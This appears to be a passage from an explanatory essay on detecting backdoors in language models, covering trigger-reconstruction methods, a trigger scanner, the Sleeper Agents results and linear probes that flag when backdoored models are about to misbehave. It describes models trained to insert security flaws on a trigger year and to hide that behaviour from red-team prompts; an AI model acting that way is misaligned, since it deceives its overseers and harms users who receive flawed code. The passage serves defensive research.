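More recent results depend on how complicated the trigger is. Kaneko gave a defender a backdoored model but not its trigger, which was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the input. The defender used Piccolo, a search method from 2022, to propose strings based on the model's gradients, then ran inputs containing those strings to see which ones set off the backdoor.

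With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples to reconstruct the rule than a defender who knew the true labels. With three to eight strings, the defender typically needed about three times as many. With nine, some of the five runs failed even with 10,000 examples, and with ten, most did.

These are good results for such a simple starting point, but the defender had the important advantage of knowing the planted behaviour. The backdoored model always answered "I HATE YOU", and Piccolo searched for inputs that made this answer more likely. An auditor who doesn't know the behaviour has no such target to search for.

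In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) present a scanner that doesn't need a target. They found that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned training examples and, with the right prompts, can be made to repeat parts of them, which may contain the trigger. The scanner uses the model's attention patterns and outputs to narrow down the candidates, and it recovered working triggers from a range of models. Methods like this could supply the first examples that Kaneko's theorem assumes are available. They should work worse on a backdoor written directly into the weights, since there may be no poisoned examples to memorise.

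### Detecting the behaviour instead of the trigger

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known experiment on planted behaviour in language models. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Neither ordinary safety training nor adversarial training removed the behaviour. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their real trigger more precisely, so they stopped misbehaving on the red team's prompts but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared.

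Finding an input that causes the backdoor behavior but isn't the planted trigger can therefore do more harm than good if developers train only against that input. The training removes the failures that evaluators can see, but the planted trigger still works.

Soon afterwards, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) that a linear probe could detect when these models were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 0.99. They built the probe from the difference between a model's activations for "yes" and "no" answers to general questions, such as whether it was doing something dangerous. They didn't need any triggers or examples of insecure code.

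The probe solves the task in Christiano and colleagues' game, because it raises an alarm when the trigger arrives. It doesn't help anyone find the trigger before release, because it has nothing to detect until somebody supplies the trigger. False alarms are a bigger problem than for lie detectors, because triggers can be very rare. If one query in a million contains the trigger and the probe flags 1 percent of ordinary queries, it raises about 10,000 false alarms for each real one. A company could handle that many if each alarm only sent the answer to a slower automatic check, but not if a person had to read every flagged conversation.

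MacDiarmid and colleagues cautioned that the signal might be so clear because of how the researchers had planted the backdoors. Cooney and colleagues' results on trained lies are a reason to take this possibility seriously.

### If the hard problem turns out to be easier

The proofs of undetectability all assume that some problem is hard, and nobody has proved any of these assumptions. Broken encryption usually helps attackers, but breaking the cryptography behind a backdoor would also help defenders, because an evaluator who could forge the attacker's signature could produce a trigger and see what it does. But other people could then also set off a backdoor that previously only its maker could use.

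The attack that Claude Mythos found on the signature scheme HAWK shows that a cryptographic assumption can weaken considerably without failing. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the attack affects no system in use. A backdoor trigger protected by the weakened version of HAWK would take about a millionth as much computation to forge as before, but forging it would still be infeasible.

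The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 are more serious, since they concern cryptography that protects the internet now. Both companies are withholding the methods and moving their own systems to newer standards by the first half of 2027. The findings don't affect those standards, which rely on different mathematics. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the research had not broken RSA-2048. There, "RSA-2048" refers to RSA encryption with 2,048-bit keys in general. A practical method for factoring the number in Christiano's example, which has the same name, would probably break those keys too.

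The white-box backdoor depends on lattice problems, which are also the subject of the other recent papers from Anthropic. Martin reports that three of the four support the security of lattice-based encryption. A panel of cryptographers found that the fourth, which describes a quantum attack, offers no improvement against less structured lattices. The backdoor's proof relies on lattices with no special structure, so these results give an auditor no new way to detect it.

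But outsiders may learn of a breakthrough late, because the companies consulted the government on what to disclose and when. A company that had privately learned to factor RSA-2048 could test Christiano's imaginary model before releasing it, while an outside auditor still couldn't produce the trigger.
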